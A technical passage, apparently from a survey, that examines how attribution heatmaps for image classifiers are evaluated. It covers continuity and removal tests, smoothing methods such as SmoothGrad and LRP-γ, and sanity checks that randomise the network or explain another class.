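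An attribution method may be right to assign relevance to a character's neighbours. Two of the models in Ty and Atienza's comparison, SRN and ABINet, use linguistic context to help read a word. Such a model may still predict the "i" in "ship" after the test has covered it, because few letters plausibly fit "sh_p". A selectivity test for that character therefore has to include patches from the entire word.

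### Handwriting without characters to recognise

Pundy, Peer and Kleber (2025), in *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification*, studied networks that identify who wrote a text, so there is no character score to explain. The networks turn a snippet of handwriting into a vector, and two snippets with similar vectors probably have the same writer. Pundy and colleagues compared pixel-wise saliency maps, computed from gradients, with the overall maps from a point-specific technique, which are enlargements of the last convolutional layer.

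They ran pixel-flipping, which they call deletion, and an insertion test, which starts from a white page and adds the highest-scored pixels first. Both tests changed only ink pixels, so blank ones couldn't distort the ranking. The score is the percentage of snippets on which a map did better than a random order. Higher is therefore better for deletion too, unlike with AUC, and a score under 50% means the map usually did worse than a random order. The table gives the range over three datasets and both tasks.

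| Network | Pixel-wise, deletion | Point-specific, deletion | Pixel-wise, insertion | Point-specific, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 57.5–97.2% | 8.0–25.6% | 92.2–100% | 97.1–99.9% |
| ResNet20 | 6.2–43.6% | 7.2–34.5% | 84.3–99.6% | 99.8–100% |
| ResNet50 | 51.1–72.0% | 7.3–28.6% | 89.3–99.7% | 89.8–99.8% |

The pixel-wise maps performed best on deletion in 15 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and task, but the point-specific maps performed best on insertion in 14. Pundy and colleagues conclude that the pixel-wise maps locate the important features more accurately. On ResNet20, however, even the pixel-wise maps did worse than random deletion on most snippets.

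The shape of the removed areas could explain much of this pattern. Pundy and colleagues suggest that deleting individual pixels may damage handwriting more than deleting many pixels from one area, which leaves text elsewhere intact for the network to use. Wang and Wang found the same effect of isolated pixels in photographs. This effect would also explain the insertion results, because a compact map restores whole strokes while a random order restores only specks. A fairer control would move each saliency map to a different part of the snippet and remove ink in that order, keeping the map's shape but making its location wrong.

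The score they recorded is also a problem, because it doesn't match what the pixel-wise maps explain. They compared each altered snippet with its own original, so the deletion test measures how quickly a snippet stops resembling itself, while the maps explain the snippet's similarity to a blank page. Comparing the altered snippet with another page by the same writer would be closer to what the network is for, and the maps would then have to explain that similarity.

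## What smoothing an explanation gains and costs

Most ways of smoothing a gradient method that jumps in the translation test either average the gradient over many similar images or compute it on a smoother version of the network. The resulting heatmap no longer describes exactly what the original network does at the original image, so the continuity score can improve while the explanation becomes less accurate.

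### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $m$ times and averages the gradients of the noisy copies:

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gradient of a copy is $(1, 0)$ if the first input is still larger after the noise and $(0, 1)$ otherwise. The difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt 2$. With many copies, the average is therefore

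$$R(x) = \left(\Phi\Big(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\Big),\ 1 - \Phi\Big(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sigma\sqrt 2}\Big)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The jump has become a slope. The first score rises from 0.16 to 0.84 as $x_1 - x_2$ goes from $-1.41\sigma$ to $1.41\sigma$, so the noise sets the width of the slope. The largest continuity ratio is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about $0.80/\sigma$.

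| Noise $\sigma$ | Relevance at (1.01, 1.00) | Ratio to (1.00, 1.01) | Ratio at half the gap | Relevance at (1.2, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 141 | 283 | (1, 0) |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 74 | 78 | (1.00, 0.00) |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 8.0 | 8.0 | (0.92, 0.08) |
| 0.3 | (0.51, 0.49) | 2.7 | 2.7 | (0.68, 0.32) |

The last column shows the drawback of smoothing. At $(1.2, 1.0)$, a small change in $x_2$ has no effect on the output, yet with the strongest noise $x_2$ gets about a third of the relevance.

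With a finite number of copies, the average isn't quite continuous. If every image gets the same 50 noise patterns, the original jump splits into 50 small ones, each with an L1 size of 0.04. Drawing new noise for every image is worse, because two runs of SmoothGrad on the same image at the border between the two regions would differ by 0.16 on average, more than the 0.11 difference between the two test points at $\sigma = 0.1$. A continuity test of SmoothGrad should therefore reuse the same noise for every image.

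For sensitivity analysis, the order of squaring and averaging also matters. As with STRExp's local explanations, positive and negative derivatives cancel only if the averaging comes first.

### Integrating from a baseline

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the image, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

$$R_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

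The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. With a black baseline and a ReLU network without biases, averaging the gradient over many points on the line from $x'$ to $x$ does not smooth out the jumps. No units switch along that line, so the gradient stays the same and the result is gradient × input. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the scores are still $(x_1, 0)$ or $(0, x_2)$.

A different baseline removes the jump in this example. Starting from $(0.2, 0)$, the scores are $(0.81, 0)$ at $(1.01, 1.00)$ and about $(0.76, 0.05)$ at $(1.00, 1.01)$, a ratio of 6.8. But the baseline now determines which input gets the credit when the two are equal. At $(1, 1)$, the baseline $(0.2, 0)$ gives $(0.8, 0)$, while $(0, 0.2)$ gives $(0, 0.8)$. Most digit networks have biases, so the line from a black image usually crosses borders, and integrated gradients does some smoothing, though the amount depends on the network.

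### Replacing ReLU with softplus

Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1 around $z = 0$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the transition sharper. In the three-unit network for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the derivative for $x_1$ near $(1, 1)$ becomes approximately $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$. This derivative changes as steeply at the border $x_1 = x_2$ as SmoothGrad's does when $\beta \approx 1.13/\sigma$, so a $\beta$ of 11 smooths about as much as SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 0.1$, without needing noisy copies of the input.

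The replacement also changes the output. With $\beta = 10$, the softplus network returns 1.07 at $(1, 1)$ instead of 1, and in a deep network every layer passes such errors on to the next. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, smoothed the activations of a trained ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a set of photographs with ten classes. Its attributions became almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, chance level. One can keep the original network for predictions and use softplus only for the heatmaps, but then the heatmaps may describe a network that no longer recognises the image. Checking the softplus network's accuracy and class score would reveal this.

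### Averaging over small shifts

Montavon and colleagues explain shifted copies of the digit, move the heatmaps back and average them. This remedy targets the translation test most directly. If the average covers $n$ neighbouring whole-pixel shifts, moving the digit by one pixel replaces only one of the $n$ heatmaps. The equivariance error therefore shrinks by a factor of about $n$ when a heatmap changes at a single position.

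Suppose the top half of a "2" holds 60% of the relevance at every position except one, where it holds 20%. Averaging over five shifts makes the share 52% at five neighbouring positions, so the largest change from a one-pixel shift falls from 40 percentage points to 8. If the network relies on different strokes at that one position, the average hides the difference.

Averaging heatmaps over shifts smooths the translation curve partly automatically, because neighbouring positions share most of their heatmaps. A smooth curve is therefore weaker evidence for a shift-averaged method than for a single heatmap. Averaging also leaves fewer test positions. With shifts of up to two pixels each way, a full-width digit in a standard MNIST image has only five positions that avoid cropping, down from nine. Each heatmap can still jump under noise, although averaging makes the jumps smaller if they don't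 all happen at once.

### Raising γ in LRP

LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\, R_k.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the z-rule, which reproduces gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the positive-share rule of deep Taylor LRP. For the three-unit network with $x_1 \ge x_2$, the score of the smaller input is

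$$R_2 = \frac{\gamma\, x_1 x_2}{2\big((1 + \gamma)x_1 - x_2\big)},$$

and $x_1$ gets the rest of the output.

| $\gamma$ | Relevance at (1.01, 1.00) | Largest continuity ratio | Relevance at (1.2, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.01, 0) | Infinite | (1.20, 0) |
| 0.04 | (0.61, 0.40) | 37 | (1.10, 0.10) |
| 0.3 | (0.53, 0.48) | 6.1 | (0.88, 0.32) |
| Very large | (0.51, 0.50) | 1.41 | (0.70, 0.50) |

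Any positive $\gamma$ removes the jump here, and the largest ratio is $\sqrt 2\,(1 + 1/\gamma)$. The jump at $\gamma = 0$ comes from a unit whose positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, so the denominator and the unit's activation both go to zero. The extra positive weight keeps the denominator away from zero. As with deep Taylor LRP, positive biases can bring the problem back.

In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) derive a bound for deeper networks. Let $c$ be the largest ratio of negative to positive input among a layer's active units. The layer can then multiply the total absolute relevance by at most

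$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}.$$

For $c = 0.95$, this bound is 39 at $\gamma = 0$, 22 at $\gamma = 0.04$ and 6.4 at $\gamma = 0.3$. The bound for the whole network is the product over its layers, so it quickly becomes too loose to predict a heatmap. But it explains why a small increase in $\gamma$ can remove so much noise.

### Stability against class sensitivity

A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly over all pixels is perfectly stable but useless. Maeß and colleagues therefore measure stability together with class sensitivity, which is how much the explanation changes when a different output class is explained.

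For one image, they explain every output and divide each heatmap by its sum. The results become the columns of a matrix, which for MNIST has 784 rows and ten columns. They then compute the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions (these have nothing to do with the noise level $\sigma$). The largest one, $\sigma_1$, represents instability. The norm of all the singular values represents class sensitivity, since if only $\sigma_1$ is above zero, the heatmaps for all classes are the same up to a factor. The combined score is

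$$\mathrm{SSM} = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}}{\sigma_1},$$

with SSM short for "stability-sensitivity metric". Higher is better, and with ten classes it lies between 1 and $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. An example with two pixels and two classes shows what it rewards:

| Shares for class A | Shares for class B | $\sigma_1$ | Norm of all | SSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
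| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 5 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The second method doesn't distinguish the classes. The third does, but its large positive and negative scores mostly cancel, so it performs hardly any better.

Their stability isn't the continuity of the translation test. It bounds the size of the relevance at a single image:

$$\|R(x)\|_2 \le \sigma_1 \|y\|_2,$$

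where $y$ is the vector of outputs to explain. When the image changes, the matrix changes too, and $\sigma_1$ doesn't measure by how much. Gradient × input on $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has shares of $(1, 0)$ on one side of the border and $(0, 1)$ on the other, so $\sigma_1$ is 1 on both sides and gives no sign of the jump. A small $\sigma_1$ does limit how large a jump can be, because two small heatmaps can't be far apart. But it also rewards spreading relevance out. An even spread over 100 pixels has an L2 norm of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for four pixels, even if the network really does use only four pixels.

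### The MNIST results

The MNIST network has six convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and one fully connected layer, and reaches 98% test accuracy. Maeß and colleagues made it deeper than the task requires to make it hard to explain. They compared four methods on 100 test images. SmoothGrad used ten noisy copies, and integrated gradients used ten steps from a black image. Shapley value sampling removes pixels in random orders and credits each one with its average effect on the output. They used 25 removal cycles and filled the removed pixels with black.

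For pixel-flipping, they removed only the top 5% of pixels, about 39 per digit, and filled the gaps by inpainting. Their third measure is entropy, which is low when a few pixels hold most of the absolute relevance. The table shows each method's median on each measure, using the setting that did best on that measure.

| Method | SSM (higher is better) | Pixel-flipping AUC (lower is better) | Entropy (lower is better) |
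|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-γ | 1.18 ($\gamma$ = 0.04) | 3.53 ($\gamma$ = 0.07) | 4.61 ($\gamma$ = 0.10) |
| SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 5.10 | 5.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.14 | 4.58 | 4.60 |
| Shapley value sampling | 1.18 | 3.49 | 4.60 |

LRP-γ and Shapley value sampling are practically tied on all three measures. Shapley values are computed by removing pixels, so it is unsurprising that they do well on a removal test. Sampling them over 25 cycles takes 19,600 forward passes per digit if each cycle removes the pixels one at a time, while LRP needs about as much computation as a few forward passes.

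SmoothGrad's poor AUC may have little to do with smoothing. Like sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad can rank blank pixels highly, which is a disadvantage under both inpainting and blackening. Multiplying it by the input, as integrated gradients does with a black baseline, would have made the comparison fairer. SmoothGrad's SSM of 1.00, the lowest possible value, could also come from dividing by the sum of a class's derivatives. The positive and negative derivatives can nearly cancel, so the division can make one column of the matrix very large. That column then determines both $\sigma_1$ and the norm, and their ratio approaches 1.

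LRP-γ also had an advantage in tuning, since the table shows its best result from 80 values of $\gamma$ but SmoothGrad's best from only four noise levels, chosen on the same 100 images. On ImageNet photographs, with 11 values of $\gamma$, the two methods tied for the best AUC at 4.81, ahead of integrated gradients at 5.03.

The best value of $\gamma$ depends on the measure. It ranges from 0.04 to 0.10 on MNIST, while on ImageNet it is 0.04 for SSM and 0.3 for the other two measures. Maeß and colleagues therefore urge caution about any single evaluation. In the two-input example, the three MNIST values give largest continuity ratios of 37, 22 and 16, compared with 1.41 for the positive-share rule, so the most selective setting can be far from the most continuous one.

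The best value of $\gamma$ also differs between networks. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of a paper by Binder and colleagues shows heatmaps for a Swin transformer, an image classifier with a very different architecture, for which $\gamma = 10$ is too low and 1,000 is suitable. Removal tests on 1,000 photographs in the same supplement also give worse results when $\gamma$ is too low or when the $\beta$ of the αβ-rule is too high.

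### The gap between the surrogate and the network

SmoothGrad's average is the gradient of a smoothed copy of the network, called a surrogate. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the network $f$ and its surrogate $\tilde f$, added up over the data:

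$$G = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|_2^2 \, dx.$$

For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the gap along a line across the border is proportional to the noise $\sigma$ and the largest continuity ratio is proportional to $1/\sigma$, so doubling the noise doubles the gap and halves the ratio.

For most methods, the surrogate is implicit and its gradient is hard to obtain, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a proxy for the gap. They compute the average spatial frequency of each heatmap, which is high for grainy heatmaps and low for smooth ones, and take its difference from the plain gradient's frequency. The table shows rescaled results for two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with softplus ($\beta = 0.9$).

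| Method | Frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Frequency, softplus | Gap, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad made the ReLU network's heatmaps much less grainy but introduced a large gap. Integrated gradients didn't make them any smoother. A network trained with softplus from the start had plain gradients that were smoother than SmoothGrad's heatmaps for the ReLU network. There was no gap, because the explanation describes the network that makes the predictions. The trend was the same on Fashion-MNIST, whose images of clothing have the same format as MNIST digits. The gradients became grainier as the activation got closer to ReLU.

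The proxy has a serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness because it doesn't change when a heatmap moves or rotates. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means that a heatmap moved three pixels off the digit would still have a proxy gap of zero, even though it would highlight the wrong pixels. Even the exact gap only measures closeness to the gradient, so a plain gradient has a gap of zero however badly it jumps and however poorly it explains what makes up the class score.

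Removal tests provide a separate check on what an explanation loses when it is smoothed. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared SmoothGrad with integrated gradients on six ImageNet classifiers. SmoothGrad's local Lipschitz estimate was 5 to 17 times lower, but its deletion score was worse on all six. Part of its stability advantage is probably due to scale, since SmoothGrad did better on only four of the six classifiers on a measure of relative change.

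Their own method shows the trade-off with a single setting. At every step from the baseline to the image, it divides the change in output among the pixels with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the partial derivative for pixel $i$ and $\tau$ is called the temperature. A very high temperature gives every pixel the same weight, which is stable but uninformative. In their tests, stability improved sharply up to a temperature of about 3 and then levelled off, while the removal scores peaked near 3 and declined beyond it. At that setting, max-sensitivity was 31 to 200 times lower than the next best method's, but relative change was only 1.4 to 13 times lower. Spreading the same total over more pixels makes all the differences between heatmaps smaller, so the relative figures are more meaningful.

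### How many copies an average needs

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, studied how quickly an average over noisy or recoloured copies settles down. For both gradients and LRP, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, so halving it takes four times as many copies. The difference is in the constant. If a pixel's score always lies in a range of width $w$, the average of

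$$m = \frac{w^2}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

copies is within $t$ of its long-run value with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. Under the positive-share rule, each pixel receives a share of the output between 0 and 1, so $w = 1$ whatever the network's weights are. For gradients, their bound on $w$ is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, which can be huge.

This guarantee is too weak to be useful for choosing $m$ in practice. Getting within 0.1 of a pixel's true share with 95% probability takes 185 copies, but the average share of an MNIST pixel is 1/784. Getting within 0.001 would take about 1.8 million copies. For LRP-α2β1 the bound is much wider, with $w = 3 \cdot 4^{n-1}$ for $n$ layers, or 12,288 for seven.

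Binder and colleagues tested three networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They computed two independent averages of 25, 50 or 100 heatmaps and measured the distance between them. The distance for squared gradients was 69 to 78,109 times as large as for two αβ-rules (the positive-share rule and LRP-α2β1). Nearly all of this difference came from the scale of the heatmaps, and the ratio fell to between 0.9 and 5.1 after they normalised the averages.

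With Gaussian noise on a ResNet-50, the normalised distance for squared gradients was 2.2 times that of the positive-share rule with 25 copies and 3.1 times with 100. It was 1.0 and 1.3 times that of LRP-α2β1. On this network, the positive-share rule therefore has a moderate advantage over squared gradients, and LRP-α2β1 has hardly any. The ratios grow with the number of copies, which suggests that the squared gradients hadn't reached the $1/\sqrt m$ rate yet, perhaps because a few copies with very large gradients dominated the average. The experiments didn't include shifts, so how many shifted copies a digit needs is still unknown.

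### Training for stable attributions

Any remedy that changes only the explanation risks describing a different network. Training might instead make the network's own gradients more stable. For each image, Mehrpanah and colleagues searched for the small change that most altered the gradient's direction, with a penalty for changing the output. Their instability score runs from 0 to about 2.

| ResNet-50 on Imagenette | Accuracy | Instability |
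|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 |
| Smoothed activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smoothed activation after training | 10% | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Tuned learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The gradient penalty made training roughly four times slower, and tuning the learning rate worked about as well. The proposed explanation is that training with large steps can't settle in sharp minima, where small changes to the weights alter the loss a lot, and that gradients at flatter minima tend to change less from one image to the next. The proof assumes a smooth loss, so it doesn't strictly cover ReLU networks. On a vision transformer, ordinary training already had a low instability of 0.11, and tuning lowered it only to 0.07.

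They explained log-probabilities instead of class scores, partly because this gives the search a second derivative to follow even in a ReLU network. Within a linear region, however, that second derivative comes entirely from softmax and doesn't point towards the region's nearest border. The search could therefore miss some of the jumps that a translation test would cross. One could easily check whether the improvement carries over by training several digit networks at different learning rates and comparing their translation curves.

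## What a good score shows about an explanation, and what it does not

A heatmap can score well on continuity or selectivity without reflecting what the network computed. Some attribution methods that never use the network would pass one or both tests.

### Heatmaps that ignore the network

Suppose a method gives every pixel a relevance of 1, whatever the image. The relevance never changes, so the continuity score is 0, the best possible value, and the heatmap explains nothing. Spreading the class score evenly over the pixels works almost as well. For any method whose scores add up to $f(x)$,

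$$\|R(x) - R(x')\|_1 \ge |f(x) - f(x')|,$$

and the even spread reaches this lower limit exactly. No method that conserves the output, LRP included, can get a better continuity score.

Pixel-flipping exposes the constant heatmap because all its pixels tie, which makes the removal order no better than a random one. A fixed heatmap that isn't flat can pass more easily. Suppose the heatmap always gives more relevance to the 25 inner patches of an MNIST image than to the 24 patches of the margin, and each inner patch contributes 1/25 of a class score of 1. With black fill, removing the inner patches first gives an AUC of 12.5 on average, compared with 24.5 for a random order. Because the heatmap is fixed, its continuity score is 0, so it passes both tests. The equivariance error would reveal that it doesn't move with the digit.

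This problem has come up in a real benchmark. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, rate the stability of explanations with

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)},$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the average change in the explanation under small, non-adversarial changes. Among the highest scorers were mutual information and a related measure of statistical dependence. Both measure how strongly each feature is associated with the model's output across a dataset, so they give the same answer for every individual input. Noise added to one input can't change them, and they get a perfect score on that part of the benchmark. Sengupta and colleagues include them only as reference baselines that don't explain individual predictions, and they state that their index doesn't replace tests of faithfulness.

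A heatmap that copies the digit's strokes is harder to recognize as a poor explanation. One such heatmap sets each pixel's relevance to its brightness, $R_i(x) = x_i$. It moves exactly with the digit, so its equivariance error is 0, and it never jumps. When it is scaled to a total relevance of 10, its continuity ratio on the vertical stroke from the continuity section is 3.2, the same as for the ideal heatmap.

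It also does reasonably well on selectivity. In the four-pixel example $f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + 5x_4$ at $(1, 1, 1, 0)$, the copy gives the three ink pixels equal relevance and the blank pixel none. Blackening the pixels in order of relevance gives an AUC of 9, averaged over the ways of breaking the tie, compared with 7 for gradient × input, 12 for a random order and 13 for sensitivity analysis. The copy therefore scores better than sensitivity analysis, even though it uses no information about the network and sensitivity analysis uses the exact gradient.

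With a different fill, the copy can score worse than a random order. If the last weight is −5, so that the blank pixel is evidence, inversion gives the copy an AUC of 6.5, compared with 2 for a random order. But gradient × input also does worse than random, at 4.5, so this result alone doesn't show which of the two uses the network. A more direct check is to change the network or the class and see whether the heatmap changes. The stroke copy stays the same for all ten classes and any network.

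### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests. The parameter test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. This network has memorised its training set but does no better than chance on new images. If an attribution method gives much the same heatmap for the altered network as for the original, its heatmaps can't reveal much about what the original learned.

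The tests covered a photo classifier and small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses neither a model nor training data. An edge detector is a more sophisticated version of the stroke copy, and people can easily mistake its output for an explanation.

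For gradient × input and integrated gradients with signed scores, the rank correlation between the original and randomised heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With absolute values, the heatmaps remained similar and still showed the shape of the input.

This effect is extreme on MNIST. Suppose ink covers a fifth of the image, with ink at 1 and background at 0, and two unrelated networks have random gradients. In both gradient × input heatmaps, every ink pixel then has a larger absolute value than every blank one, so the rank correlation between the heatmaps is 0.98 for absolute values, but 0 when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues found the same effect when they multiplied a fixed input by random vectors, and concluded that the input's structure dominates the product, especially for sparse inputs such as digits. The visible "2" in a gradient × input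 heatmap is therefore hardly any evidence that the method has found what the network uses.

A method can produce similar heatmaps for a trained network and a random one even when it depends on the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the digit is the only object in an MNIST image. A random network may respond to it too, so a correct explanation could highlight the digit for both networks.

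To separate the two possibilities, they designed tasks for which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than a random network would. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, and each reached 99% accuracy. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. On pairs of small photographs where only one photo determined the label, both methods highlighted that photo.

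Guided backpropagation can therefore reflect what a network has learned, despite failing the original tests. Yona and Greenfeld don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model, but they doubt that randomisation is strict enough to separate good methods from bad. Their added shapes would also make a good control for the translation and removal tests. On an image with a digit and a rectangle, the stroke copy highlights both, even if the network was trained to ignore the rectangle.

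### Explaining another class

The most serious evidence against deep Taylor LRP comes from Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*. They tested methods that change the rules of backpropagation on two large photo classifiers and a six-layer network for small colour photographs. Randomising the last layer, or explaining a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, hardly changed the heatmaps of deep Taylor LRP, LRP-α2β1 and several related methods. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the LRP heatmap for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles Spaniel".

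This happens because relevance is passed down only along positive contributions. Each step down a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, which mixes the relevance of the units above. After many layers, the result depends almost not at all on how relevance was distributed at the top. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of these matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into the same heatmap up to a scaling factor.

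In a small example with two units per layer, each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30% to the other unit in that lower layer. Class A starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and class B with all of it on the second.

| Layers | Shares for class A | Shares for class B | L1 difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.80 |
| 3 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.13 |
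| 6 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.008 |

This mixing also improves the continuity score. Suppose moving the digit slightly switched all the relevance at the top from one unit to the other. The L1 change would be 2 at the top but only 0.008 six layers down. Part of deep Taylor LRP's smoothness in the translation test could therefore come from losing information about the class. We can't tell from the tutorial's plot how large that part is, because the plot shows the explanation of only one class.

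The effect also appears in shallower networks. Sixt and colleagues sent random relevance vectors down from the top of their six-layer network and compared the results at each location. Under the positive-share rule, the median cosine similarity was above 0.999999. Two things may weaken the effect on digits. Convolution layers with small filters mix relevance only between neighbouring positions, so the coarse distribution over the image can survive. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* also points out that Montavon and colleagues advised using few fully connected layers, so that relevance keeps its link to the class.

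A partial remedy is to use the z-rule, which keeps negative contributions, in the fully connected layers and a positive rule in the convolution layers. The heatmaps then change with the class, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly whole areas of the image became brighter or darker, while the fine detail within each area stayed the same. That could be enough to tell an "i" from an "l" if the dot and the stem fall into different areas.

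This problem could easily go unnoticed on MNIST. Every image has one digit, so a heatmap that highlights the strokes looks right for the correct class, and few people ask for the explanation of a wrong one. Comparing the heatmaps for "2" and "7" on the same image takes only one extra backward pass. The heatmaps may overlap, since the two digits share strokes, but one shouldn't be a scaled copy of the other.

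### The reply from LRP's developers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, including Montavon, Samek and Müller, defend LRP by questioning the randomisation tests. On three photo classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation tests. But when the researchers replaced the highest-scored regions with blurred copies, the same methods clearly outperformed gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

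The first of their two reasons for the conflict is that noise improves the randomisation score. A common way to compare heatmaps is structural similarity (SSIM), which depends on how strongly two images vary together within small patches. Two heatmaps of pure noise don't vary together at all, so a method that produced random heatmaps would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an unearned advantage.

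The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still behaves partly like the original. If the lower layers don't respond to a plain background, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a correct heatmap leaves it blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues give a formula that applies to two equally large groups of units with random weights. If one group is at least ten times as active as the other and its contribution to the unit above is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Skip connections preserve even more of the original network. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

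They conclude that randomisation can show whether a method responds to the network's parameters at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that do. This seems right, and it is a fair criticism of ranking methods by similarity score.

The reply answers the class experiment less well. Explaining "dog" instead of "cat" changes no weights, so a half-preserved network can't account for the similar heatmaps. The two classes may share some evidence, but they are unlikely to share all of it in a photo of one cat and one dog. The reply's main illustration of similar heatmaps also uses a mixture of LRP rules that keeps negative contributions, not the pure positive-share rule that failed most clearly.

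Good removal results don't show that a heatmap is specific to one class either. If a photo contains one object and the heatmap highlights it, removing the highlighted pixels will lower the score quickly, even if the heatmap would look the same for every other class. LRP can therefore be good at finding pixels the network needs but bad at showing which class they support. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that removal tests rely on partly implausible images and that the results depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

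The CLEVR-XAI benchmark can also give a high score to a method whose heatmaps don't depend on the answer being explained. In this benchmark, a network answers questions about images of simple objects, so the correct object to highlight is known. The positive-share rule scored very well, and the benchmark's creators suggested that this problem might matter only in extremely deep networks. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* reports a repeat of the setup with a network of similar accuracy and 1,000 heatmaps. Asking a different question moved the heatmap to other objects, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question left it visually unchanged. The question enters this network below the layers whose influence on the heatmap is lost, so the heatmap can depend on the question without depending on the answer.

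### The dispute over deep Taylor theory

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* disputes the derivation of LRP from Taylor expansions, which people sometimes cite as a reason to trust LRP. A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Expanding layer by layer was meant to make good root points easier to find, but the paper proves that it can't enlarge the region they must come from.

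Two cases remain. If the root points stay fixed while the input varies within a linear region, the relevance reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With a black root point that has no relevance, this is gradient × input again. The root point may also change abruptly at a border, so nothing in the theory requires a continuous explanation. If the root points do vary with the input, the way they vary adds a term of its own to the relevance. The theory hardly restricts this term, so a suitable choice of root points can justify any heatmap at all.

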